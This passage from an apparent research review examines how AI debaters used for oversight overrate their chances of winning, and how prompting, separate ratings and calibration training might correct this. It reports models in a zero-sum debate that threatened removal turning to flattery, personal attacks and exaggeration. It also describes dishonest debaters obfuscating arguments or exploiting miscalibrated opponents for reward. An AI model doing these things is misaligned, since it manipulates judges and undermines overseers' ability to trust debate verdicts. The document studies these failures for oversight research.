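| Average shift in confidence towards the truth, mainstream participants | +15.3 | −12.6 |
| Average shift in confidence towards the truth, sceptics | +14.6 | +6.9 |

A person who always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. Participants did worse than that after hearing a single adviser, and only slightly better after hearing a debate. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

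In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known topics in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single adviser. Comparing these changes overstates debate's advantage, because the judges who heard debates started below 50%, so even random guessing would have improved their accuracy. With about a hundred people in each condition, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

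However, judges were right more often when they were confident after a debate. In a larger group that included people who would later discuss the question with others, 61.3% of judgments were correct. Of the 27.6% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct. Someone using these verdicts to train an AI system could therefore give more weight to the confident ones, although a quarter of those would still be wrong.

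Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and the small model Gemma 3 (4B) fell from 72% to 48%. A debate that helps people may not help a weaker model.

These studies measured how confident the judges were but not how they used the debaters' confidence. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same debates with and without the debaters' win estimates. If the estimates make judges more confident but no more accurate, it would be better to keep them private.

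### Competitive pressure

Telling debaters that only one of them can win may encourage them to exaggerate. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied this in groups of four models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In ordinary discussions, the models worked on a task together. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model then scored the answers, giving higher scores for more flattery, inflammatory language, personal attacks and exaggerated claims about the debaters' own proposals.

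| Task | Ordinary discussion | Competition | Competition with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The answers also got worse. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 24% to 20%, and the factuality score for the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26. A fair judge, which commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, reduced the competitive behaviour but did not always improve the answers. With this judge, accuracy on the factual questions fell further, to 10%.

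These results don't show that every zero-sum debate has this effect, because the prompt introduced both a single winner and a threat of removal. Oversight debate needs only a single winner, so a useful comparison would leave out the threat. The results do suggest that debaters may sometimes give high win estimates to persuade others, which is another reason to ask for the estimates privately.

### Debaters of unequal strength

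When one debater is much more skilled, the verdict may depend more on skill than on who is right. In the moral debates, o3 won 76% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the models spoke in turn, even after the researchers balanced which sides the models defended. An overseer could not rely on the weaker debater to report such a mismatch, since Prasad and Nguyen's debaters gave almost the same win estimates even when the prompt described the opponent as highly skilled. Measuring the debaters' relative strength from their past results would be safer.

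Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee an even contest either, because one role may be easier than the other. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, the critic's replies grew longer and it soon won almost every debate. Limiting its replies to 150 words or fewer restored the balance but prevented it from explaining complicated objections in full. Speaking order matters too. When debaters took turns, the judge in the moral debates favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at the same time, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

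A gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees is a separate problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which addresses this problem, cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

### When debaters have to give probabilities

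Some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and an opponent can always find a doubtful one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has claimed too much confidence in it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) build their game around such probabilities in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They want to prevent a dishonest debater from splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime because it has no factors in any of ten ranges. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. In the original game, an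 honest opponent would have to find the false claim to win.

In the new game, one debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim to examine and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one directly. In the last round, if the prover says that a probability p is too low, its reward is

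outcome − p

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the prover says that p is too high, its reward is p − outcome. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Earlier rounds use the same idea to check whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim as long as it reports its uncertainty honestly.

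These are probabilities that claims are true, not estimates of the chance of winning, and a debater might be calibrated about one but badly wrong about the other. The estimator still has to consider its opponent, because the prover chooses which claim to examine. If the prover secretly knows which of the ten claims is false, it can pick that one, say that 90% is too high and gain 0.9. The estimator's probabilities were right on average but too high for the claim the prover picked. This resembles the winner's curse, where a bidder's estimates are right on average but too high in the auctions it wins.

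Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit such losses if it can use somewhat more computing power than the prover. The computing power it needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so a round can't have many claims. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If the probability that each claim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρε.

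Suppose we judge a drug effective if most studies of it were favourable, and two thirds were. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion worthless. The game may reject a correct proof of this kind. A revision of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

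The results are theoretical, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to others. Models that routinely overstate their confidence would make poor estimators. If a model gave a 95% probability to claims that were true only 80% of the time, a prover could gain an average of 0.15 per claim in the last round by always saying "too high", without understanding any of the claims.

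## Can prompting correct the error?

Prompts can make language models less overconfident about winning, but no experiment has shown that they make models better at telling strong opponents from weak ones. In debates, two prompts that asked models to consider other points of view still left them far too confident. Calculating a win estimate from separate judgments of the two sides may work better than asking a competing model to be fair.

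### Asking why the opponent could win

Prasad and Nguyen tried these two prompts in self-debates with the same ten models, all from early 2025 or before. Neither prompt stated the odds of winning. The self-criticism prompt told each copy to think about why it would win but also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". The perspective prompt used a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that has a model look at a problem from other points of view.

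| Prompt | Opening estimate | Rebuttal estimate | Closing estimate | Rise | Expected Brier score at closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points | 0.34 |
| Self-criticism | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Perspective | 71.0% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 5.7 points | 0.34 |

The last column assumes that every copy had an even chance, so a debater that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

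Prasad and Nguyen conclude that such prompts can reduce overconfidence, and confidence did rise less during the debate. But the self-criticism prompt did not lower the opening estimates, and the closing estimates were only 5 points lower than without it. After the last speech, the two copies' estimated chances of winning still added up to about 140%. The perspective prompt helped even less. Confidence rose less only because the debaters started higher, and they finished slightly more confident than those that received no extra prompt.

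The self-criticism prompt may have worked late in the debate because the copies had no opposing speeches to examine before then. If the prompt led debaters to take their opponent's speeches more seriously, their confidence should have risen more slowly, as it did. If it had only encouraged lower estimates, the opening estimates should have fallen too. This is weak evidence that the prompt reduced opponent neglect specifically, because the models reacted so differently. QwQ closed at 73% confidence with the prompt and 88% without it, while DeepSeek Chat closed at 70% with it and 62% without it.

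The prompt's wording may also have limited its effect. It asked why the debater *will* win and why the opponent *could* win, which presents the debater's win as expected and the opponent's as only possible. A fairer version would ask for the best reasons why each side might win, starting with the opponent. Telling debaters that they had an even chance of winning lowered their opening estimates much more, but that only works when someone already knows the odds.

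### Lower estimates or better ones?

Every debater in these tests faced a copy of itself, so a prompt that made models answer 50% every time would have looked perfect. The same prompt would be much less useful against a mixture of opponents. If a debater beats the weak half of its opponents 80% of the time and the strong half 20% of the time, an answer of 50% matches its overall win rate but is off by 30 percentage points for each group.

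| Debater | Estimate against weak opponents | Estimate against strong opponents | Average | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the opponent | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Too confident, but tells them apart | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.21 |
| The same, lowered by 20 points | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.17 |
| States its true chances | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 |

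The debater that always says 50% satisfies the sum rule and is calibrated, since it wins half of its debates, but it can't tell which debates it should concede. The debater that says 90% and 50% is 20 points too confident on average, yet it gets a better score, and subtracting 20 points would remove most of its remaining error. Lowering the estimates of the debater that always says 80% would not help it recognise a strong opponent.

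Researchers should therefore test whether a prompt brings the average estimate closer to the actual win rate and whether it widens the gap between estimates against weak and strong opponents. Prasad and Nguyen could test only the first with their self-debates.

### Searching for faults

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured agents' confidence in solutions to programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether the code works. Three models that newer ones have since overtaken, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each attempted 100 difficult changes to existing software. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. In another version, the researchers prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the probability.

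| Model | Solutions that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug search | Brier score, ordinary review | Brier score, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In one case, an ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer that searched for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25%. The fix failed. Searching for bugs gave the best calibration of the individual methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, at about twice the cost per task. Even so, all three models would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

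Part of the improvement, and all of it for one model, came from the models lowering their estimates whether or not the solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for those that failed, so it became no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 and 18 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 8 and 16. Those two models may have become better at telling working solutions from failed ones, but so few solutions worked that the differences could be due to chance.

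Looking for specific faults should also work in contests, since a debater can search for an objection it never answered just as a reviewer can search for a bug. But a programming task has no opponent, and a debater that looks for faults only in its own case may correct its average estimate of its chances without paying any more attention to the other side.

The two-weight model shows how this works. Suppose a debater with a strength of 1 gives full weight to its own strength and half weight to its opponent's. Searching for faults then lowers its estimate of its own strength to 0.5.

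| Opponent's strength | True chance of winning | Estimate before the search | Estimate after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 38% |

The estimate against an equal opponent is now exactly right. But the gap between the estimates against the weakest and strongest opponents is still only about 24 points, when it should be 46.

Lower estimates also helped the reviewers because most of the solutions failed. But in a contest between equals, half of the competitors win, and on a hard task opponent neglect makes both sides too pessimistic. Prompting competitors to look only for faults in their own cases would then make the error worse. They should look for strengths as well as faults in both sides' cases.

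### Warning people about egocentrism

Telling people to consider both sides has had mixed results. In their trivia and listing contests, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues strongly warned half of the students that both players' results matter equally and that people mistakenly tend to think only about their own. They told these students to consider both players before each estimate. These students also guessed both players' scores before estimating their chances, while the others guessed the scores afterwards.

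The table shows two correlations for each contest. The first is between how easy a category was and how likely students thought they were to win it. An easy category helps both players, so this correlation should be close to zero. The second is between students' estimates and their actual wins. This one should be as high as possible.

| Contest | Ease and estimates, no warning | Ease and estimates, warning | Estimates and wins, no warning | Estimates and wins, warning |
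|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Listing | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Listing, after hearing the competitor | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

In the first two contests, the warning made students less optimistic about easy categories and less pessimistic about hard ones. It did not help them predict which categories they would win. Brier scores improved by about 0.02 in those contests and worsened by about 0.02 in the third, but these changes could be due to chance.

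The students did follow the instructions. In trivia, the weight they put on the comparison with the competitor (λ) rose from 0.22 to 0.59. But they knew little about the competitor. The leads they predicted correlated only 0.16 with their actual leads, so relying more on those predictions could hardly improve their judgment. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues suspect that the warning removed justified as well as unjustified egocentrism.

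They conclude that urging people to be less egocentric has no practical downside. The third contest gives some reason to doubt this, because the correlation between estimates and wins fell from 0.53 to 0.43 among students who had already heard about their competitor's strengths. That drop may have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

This suggests that how much a reminder to consider the opponent helps a language model depends on what the model knows about the opponent. A model in a debate should benefit more from the reminder after reading the opposing speeches than before. Researchers should also test the reminder separately from the order of the questions, because we can't tell from the students' results which of the two made the difference.

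### Judging the two sides separately

A developer could ask a competitor about each side separately and combine the answers with arithmetic, rather than asking it to weigh both sides fairly. The table shows one way to do this. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on contests between language models.

| Step | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model rate each side's case in a separate conversation, without saying which is its own | Own case 8 out of 10, opponent's 6 | A proposal, based on results with factual answers and with students |
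| Show it both ratings and ask for each side's chance of winning, again separately | Own chance 80%, opponent's 60% | Researchers have tested separate questions on factual answers |
| Rescale the two chances so that they add up to 100% | 57% and 43% | Researchers have tested rescaling on factual answers |

The rescaled chance is

own chance / (own chance + opponent's chance) = 80 / (80 + 60) = 57%

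*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* used the same formula when models gave probabilities for multiple-choice answers that did not add up to 100%.

Rescaling corrects only some errors. A model that tends to state high numbers might give each side 73%, which rescaling changes to 50% each. Focalism is just as easy to correct, because it raises or lowers the chances of whichever side the question names. But a debater that favours itself might say 73% for itself and 27% for its opponent. Those numbers already add up to 100%, so rescaling doesn't change them, even if the opponent also gives itself 73%. The procedure therefore begins by asking for ratings without revealing which case is the model's own. Models became less confident in their own answers when those answers were presented as the user's, so hiding whose speech is whose may have a similar effect.

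An overseer who has both debaters' estimates can also rescale them so that they sum to 100%. If both debaters give themselves an 83% chance, each estimate becomes 50%. But if they both say 83% in every debate, the result is always 50% and carries no information about who is ahead.

The simple formula may also make estimates too cautious. Suppose a model really believes that it has a 62% chance of winning, but its habit of stating high numbers adds 0.9 to the log-odds of any chance it states. It will say 80% for itself and 60% for its opponent. Taking half the difference between the two log-odds recovers its real belief:

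(1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49, or 62%

Dividing by the total gives only 57%. Which formula works better depends on how models inflate their numbers, so researchers should compare both with real results.

Research on factual questions supports asking about each option separately. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had models rate their confidence in each possible answer separately, then rescaled the ratings. This produced better calibration than showing a model all the answers together, which hides any inconsistency between its separate judgments. Models were also more often right when their separate estimates were consistent. If a model's estimates for the two sides of a debate add up to 140%, that might therefore be a useful sign that its judgment of who is winning is unreliable, and the total would be worth recording before rescaling.

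Other results are less encouraging. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that mechanical rescaling improved calibration only on hard tasks. It also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, especially when the possible answers weren't fixed in advance. This problem may be less severe in a debate, which has only two outcomes. In earlier work described in *Hearsay or Fact?*, GPT-4 was better calibrated on two sets of questions, but worse on a third, when it gave probabilities for four possible answers instead of one.

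The best evidence from contests comes from a calculation by Windschitl, Rose and colleagues. They took the scores that unwarned students had guessed for themselves and their competitors, and calculated each student's chance of winning by dividing the student's own guessed score by the sum of both.

These calculated chances were less correlated with ease than the chances the students had stated. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.31 in trivia, from 0.50 to 0.31 in the listing contest, and from 0.32 to 0.17 in the contest where students had heard from the competitor. The correlation with actual wins barely changed, moving from 0.15 to 0.10, from 0.38 to 0.41 and from 0.53 to 0.54, in the same order. In all three contests, the calculated chances did at least as well on both measures as the estimates of the students who received the warning.

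The students' guesses thus contained a fairer comparison than the one they made themselves. The same may be true of a language model that can rate two speeches sensibly but overrates its chances of winning. However, the ratio of two ratings isn't necessarily the probability of winning. A careful judge might prefer a speech rated 8 to one rated 6 nearly every time, and an erratic judge only slightly more than half the time.

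### Asking an outside model

A model that isn't competing has no side to favour, and AI systems have become very good at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a program built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. That rank overstates its performance a little, because it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on most of the questions. Later in the year, the organisers of ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the best human forecasters, published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

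These results concern events in the world, not debates between AI systems. To predict a debate, a model must anticipate the judge as well as assess the arguments. A weak outsider may also misjudge a contest between stronger models. An agent in a negotiation would have to share private information, such as its reservation price, to get a useful forecast from an outsider.

Reviewers with no stake in the result can also be poorly calibrated. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewers had not written the solutions they assessed, yet they were badly overconfident. Using a different company's model did not solve the problem. In a small test with 25 tasks, every average estimate was too high. GPT-5.2-Codex gave Gemini 3 Pro's solutions an average 51% chance of success, compared with 74% for its own. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions an average 91% chance, compared with 72% for its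 own.

An outsider that has to divide 100 points between the two sides of a contest can't be too optimistic about both. It may still favour the side it reads first or the one named in the question. A developer could label the debaters A and B, ask for a forecast, then swap the labels and the order and ask again. If the outsider gives a debater 70% the first time and 60% the second, the average is 65%, and the 10-point difference shows how much the presentation affected the forecast.

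The cheapest outside forecaster is another copy of the debater in a fresh conversation. It would have the same ability to judge the speeches but no instruction to win. Researchers could give the same transcripts to this copy and to a stronger model from another company, then compare their Brier scores and how much each one changes its forecast when a weak opponent replaces a strong one.

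## Can training or feedback correct the error?

Feedback and training can make competitors less overconfident, but there is little evidence that either teaches them to weigh the opponent properly. People who compete repeatedly improve mostly at the contests they have already played. Language models can learn to state more accurate confidence levels, though the main experiments used tasks with no opponent.

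### What people learn from repeated contests

In *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008), pairs of students played trivia over several rounds. Before each round, the students estimated their chances of winning easy and hard categories. Afterwards, they learned both players' scores and who had won. The table shows how much higher their estimates were in easy categories than in hard ones. By the sum rule, the gap should have been close to zero.

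| Categories | Rounds | Gap in first round | Gap in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ones every round | 3 | 35.7 points | 33.7 points |
| The same two, judged alongside two that were never played | 3 | 25.7 points | 20.8 points |
| The same two | 6 | 18.9 points | 9.5 points |
| The same two, in a repeat with different categories | 6 | 25.5 points | 9.2 points |

After the last of these experiments, the 54 students estimated their chances against the same competitor in ten new categories. The gap jumped to 36.8 points, about as large as it was for beginners in the first experiment. After six rounds, the students still had not learned that a hard category is usually hard for the competitor too.

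The students' ratings of the competitor's knowledge hardly changed over the six rounds, but those ratings began to affect their win estimates. In a regression, the weight on the competitor's knowledge rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.79 in the fourth, then fell to 0.43 in the last. The weight on their own knowledge rose from 0.74 to 1.22, then fell back to 0.76. Rose and Windschitl think the students only became surer of what the competitor knew about those two subjects. In a new category they were unsure again and went back to relying on their own knowledge.

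People learn little from wins and losses alone, because a student who expects to win every easy category and lose every hard one will still be right about half the time. Both players' scores are more informative, because they show that both did well or that both did badly. Even then, people may not apply what they learn to new situations. Rose and Windschitl cite Kagel and Levin's auction experiments, in which people learned to bid sensibly against two rivals and then bid badly again when they faced five.

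Learning carried over better when students could see why a task was hard for everyone. In a later experiment, pairs of students tossed objects at a target, some easy to aim, such as a beanbag, and others hard, such as a paper plate. The gap fell from 18 points to 11 after one round and to 7 by the sixth, and it was only 8 with new objects. Students who saw a paper plate veer off course could guess that it would do the same for any thrower. But unlike the trivia players, they also watched their opponents practice with the new objects before giving their estimates.

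### Showing a model its past results

A researcher can give a language model similar experience by leaving its earlier successes and failures in the conversation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this with programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Before each contract, it stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it learned the result. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

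Each model worked through 512 sequences of nine contracts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do exactly half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

By the ninth contract, every model still overestimated its chances on average. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and still earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Most of the gain came from caution, because these models had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

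The models' decisions mostly followed their stated estimates, which suggests that the estimates were sincere. But the models got feedback only on contracts they accepted, so they never learned whether they would have succeeded at the ones they declined. An agent that avoids certain opponents would likewise never learn whether it could have beaten them.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every step of long programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. This resembles the rise in confidence during debates, but these tasks had no opponent, which is a reason to doubt that opponent neglect caused all of the rise in debates.

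A debater's record would have to include who its opponents were. A debater that learns it lost five of its last ten debates can conclude that it should more often put its chances at 50%. If it also learns that it beat four of five weak opponents and one of five strong ones, it has a reason to consider who it is facing. Researchers could test this by giving each kind of record to a separate copy of one model, then comparing the copies' estimates against new weak and strong opponents.

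### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. To teach honest estimates this way, developers need a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. One such reward is 1 minus the Brier score, because an honest estimate gives the lowest Brier score on average. A model with a 20% chance of winning receives an average reward of 0.84 if its estimate is 20%, 0.75 if its estimate is 50% and 0.48 if its estimate is 80%.

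Some scoring rules look as sensible as the squared penalty but fail. If the score is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome, without squaring, a model with a 60% chance of winning averages 0.52 for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the Brier reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in a text game about household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventually finishing the task, and Hathidara scored all these estimates against the result when the attempt ended. Across four versions of the training, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

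Those numbers overstate the method's benefit. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always said 5.7% would have scored 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate. The agents also gained some foresight. In the first three steps of each attempt, where the success rate was 20%, they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, which beat the 0.161 that a constant answer would have scored. They had become better at recognising early on which tasks they would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although in a second game they did improve at this at the start of each attempt. A debater that could only recognise which tasks it would fail might know which motions suit it and still not notice that it is losing.

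None of the four versions used the Brier reward on its own. One added a small bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%, to stop the agent from settling on extremes. With that bonus, an agent whose true chance of winning is 20% gets the highest expected reward by saying 29%, so the reward was no longer quite proper.

### Confidence in cooperative debate

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to models that debate cooperatively. Five copies of a small Llama or Qwen model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers rewarded accurate ratings with a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, and then trained the models to use one another's ratings when revising.

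On hard questions, the first stage of training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26 points to 17 for Llama and from 22 to 15 for Qwen. The reported Brier scores improved far more, from 0.217 to 0.069 for Llama and from 0.212 to 0.046 for Qwen, but 0.046 is too low to be an ordinary Brier score. The trained Qwen gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 75% of such pairs. In the other 25%, the two squared errors must add up to at least 0.5. Since 42% of the answers were wrong, the score must be at least about 0.42 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.052. The smaller improvement in the average gap is therefore safer to rely on.

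Debates between the trained models were also somewhat more accurate than a majority vote. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's accuracy was 35% with debate and 29% with a majority vote, while Qwen's was 35% with debate and 33.5% with a majority vote.

During the second stage, the models stopped discussing one another's reasoning and gave only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues began rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". A competitive debater could earn such a reward by mentioning its opponent often, without giving the opponent's case any more weight.

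A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers afterwards. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, compared models' confidence with their accuracy on a separate set of questions, then fitted a curve to convert one into the other. A common choice is Platt scaling:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

where s is the stated confidence and the researchers fit A and B to the data. When GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (70B) could see each other's corrected confidence, their joint accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 78% to 83%. Some of this may come from the final vote, since disagreements went to the more confident model instead of being settled at random. But each model's own final answers improved as well.

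In a contest, such a curve could remove general optimism but not opponent neglect, because it gives equal estimates the same correction. Applying it to the log-odds in the two-weight model multiplies both weights by A, so the opponent's share of the total weight stays as small as before.

Platt scaling also assumes that accuracy either consistently rises or consistently falls as confidence increases. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, a 2026 study of cooperative debate, answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, and those given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time. Confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first and only 0.10 with being right.

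All of this work concerns whether an answer is correct, which is different from whether a debater will win. Five copies of a model can each be 90% confident in the same answer and all be right, but five competitors for one prize can't each have a 90% chance of winning it. Whether an answer is correct also doesn't depend on who else is answering, while a speech that beats one opponent may lose to another. So a model can become perfectly calibrated about its answers without taking any opponent into account. Even a debater that is certain of its answer has to allow for a skilled opponent and a fallible judge.

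### Why self-play is not enough

The obvious way to train win estimates is self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. Scoring both copies' estimates against the result penalizes overconfidence, since one copy always loses. But when a model knows only that it faces its equal, the right estimate is always 50%, so the model can earn the best possible reward by saying 50% every time and ignoring the opponent.

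Suppose the model faces weak, evenly matched and strong opponents equally often, and its true chances of winning against them are 80%, 50% and 20%.

| Debater | Expected Brier score against copies | Expected Brier score against varied opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States its true chance | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The last figure is (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16) / 3. Knowing the opponent's strength improves the score by 0.06 against varied opponents but doesn't improve it against copies.

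Self-play is still of some use once the debaters have read the speeches, because two copies of the same model don't always argue equally well. But the differences may be small. If a careful reader could tell only that the chances are 55% to 45%, reading both speeches would improve the score by just 0.05², or 0.0025.

Even with varied opponents, a debater's first and easiest improvement doesn't require learning anything about them. A debater that always says 80% improves its score by 0.09 when it switches to always saying 50%. Most of the improvement in Hathidara's agents likewise came from the base rate. Developers who look only at average confidence might stop after this gain.

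Experiments with games suggest that the choice of opponents matters. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game and varied how often they played fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. One of these variations produced the agent that did best against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models), but it was among the weakest against the other trained agents. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), agents learned from imitating stronger players, but they learned less when the gap in skill was large. For win estimates, an opponent that always wins is as uninformative as a copy, because an estimate of 0% is always right.

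These agents learned to win rather than to predict whether they would. So did those in *EpiAgent* (2026), which adds a stage of "epistemic" updates to self-play and tests language models against unfamiliar opponents in bargaining and a simple form of poker. *SkyNet* (2026) did train a game-playing network to predict the winner, as it played against itself and a pool of opponents, but the network was not a language model. Its prediction error fell from about 1.16 to below 0.02, and it won 72% of its test games against simple programs, compared with 47% for a version without these predictions. However, the error was measured during training, so it doesn't show how well the network would judge its chances against an opponent it had never played.

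A trained debater would have to judge its chances accurately in unfamiliar contests too, since the trivia players' progress vanished when the categories changed. To test this, developers should hold back some opponents, and preferably whole types of contest, until training is over. Hathidara's second game isn't such a test, because the agent was trained afresh for it.

### Verdicts as training data

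Debate results are less reliable for training than chess results, because the winner is decided by a judge's opinion rather than by the rules. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people judged about 70% of claims correctly after debates between two AI systems. Suppose a judge likewise gives the win to the wrong debater 30% of the time, at random. A debater that deserves to win 80% of its debates against weak opponents would then win 62%, and one that deserves to win 20% against strong opponents would win 38%. The benefit of knowing the opponent would shrink from 0.06 to about 0.01, so training would need far more debates to teach the same thing.

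Consistent bias in a judge is harder to fix, because more debates only teach the debater that bias more thoroughly. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a prior belief about the topic and told them to take it into account. A debater trained with one such judge would learn what that judge believes, so its estimates of its chances would be right for that judge but could be badly wrong for another.

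Researchers can avoid the problem when they control the opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models play a guessing game against programs whose probability of making each move is known exactly, so the researchers can score a model's forecast against the true probability instead of a single move. In debates, where the true probability is unknown, researchers could get a fair estimate of each side's chances by repeating the same match-up many times before several judges.

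Whether feedback corrects the error also depends on what the judge is asked. Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a model that accurately predicted the results of simulated robot pushes and trained it on truthful verdicts about which of two descriptions was closer to what had happened. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulations of those pushes. A description can win a comparison by being nearly right, even if the event it describes never happens. The same comparisons did not cause this distortion when the researchers used a training method that accounted for the judge's rule. For win estimates, the simplest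 precaution is to score them against who won rather than ask a judge which of two estimates seems better.

### When confidence itself pays

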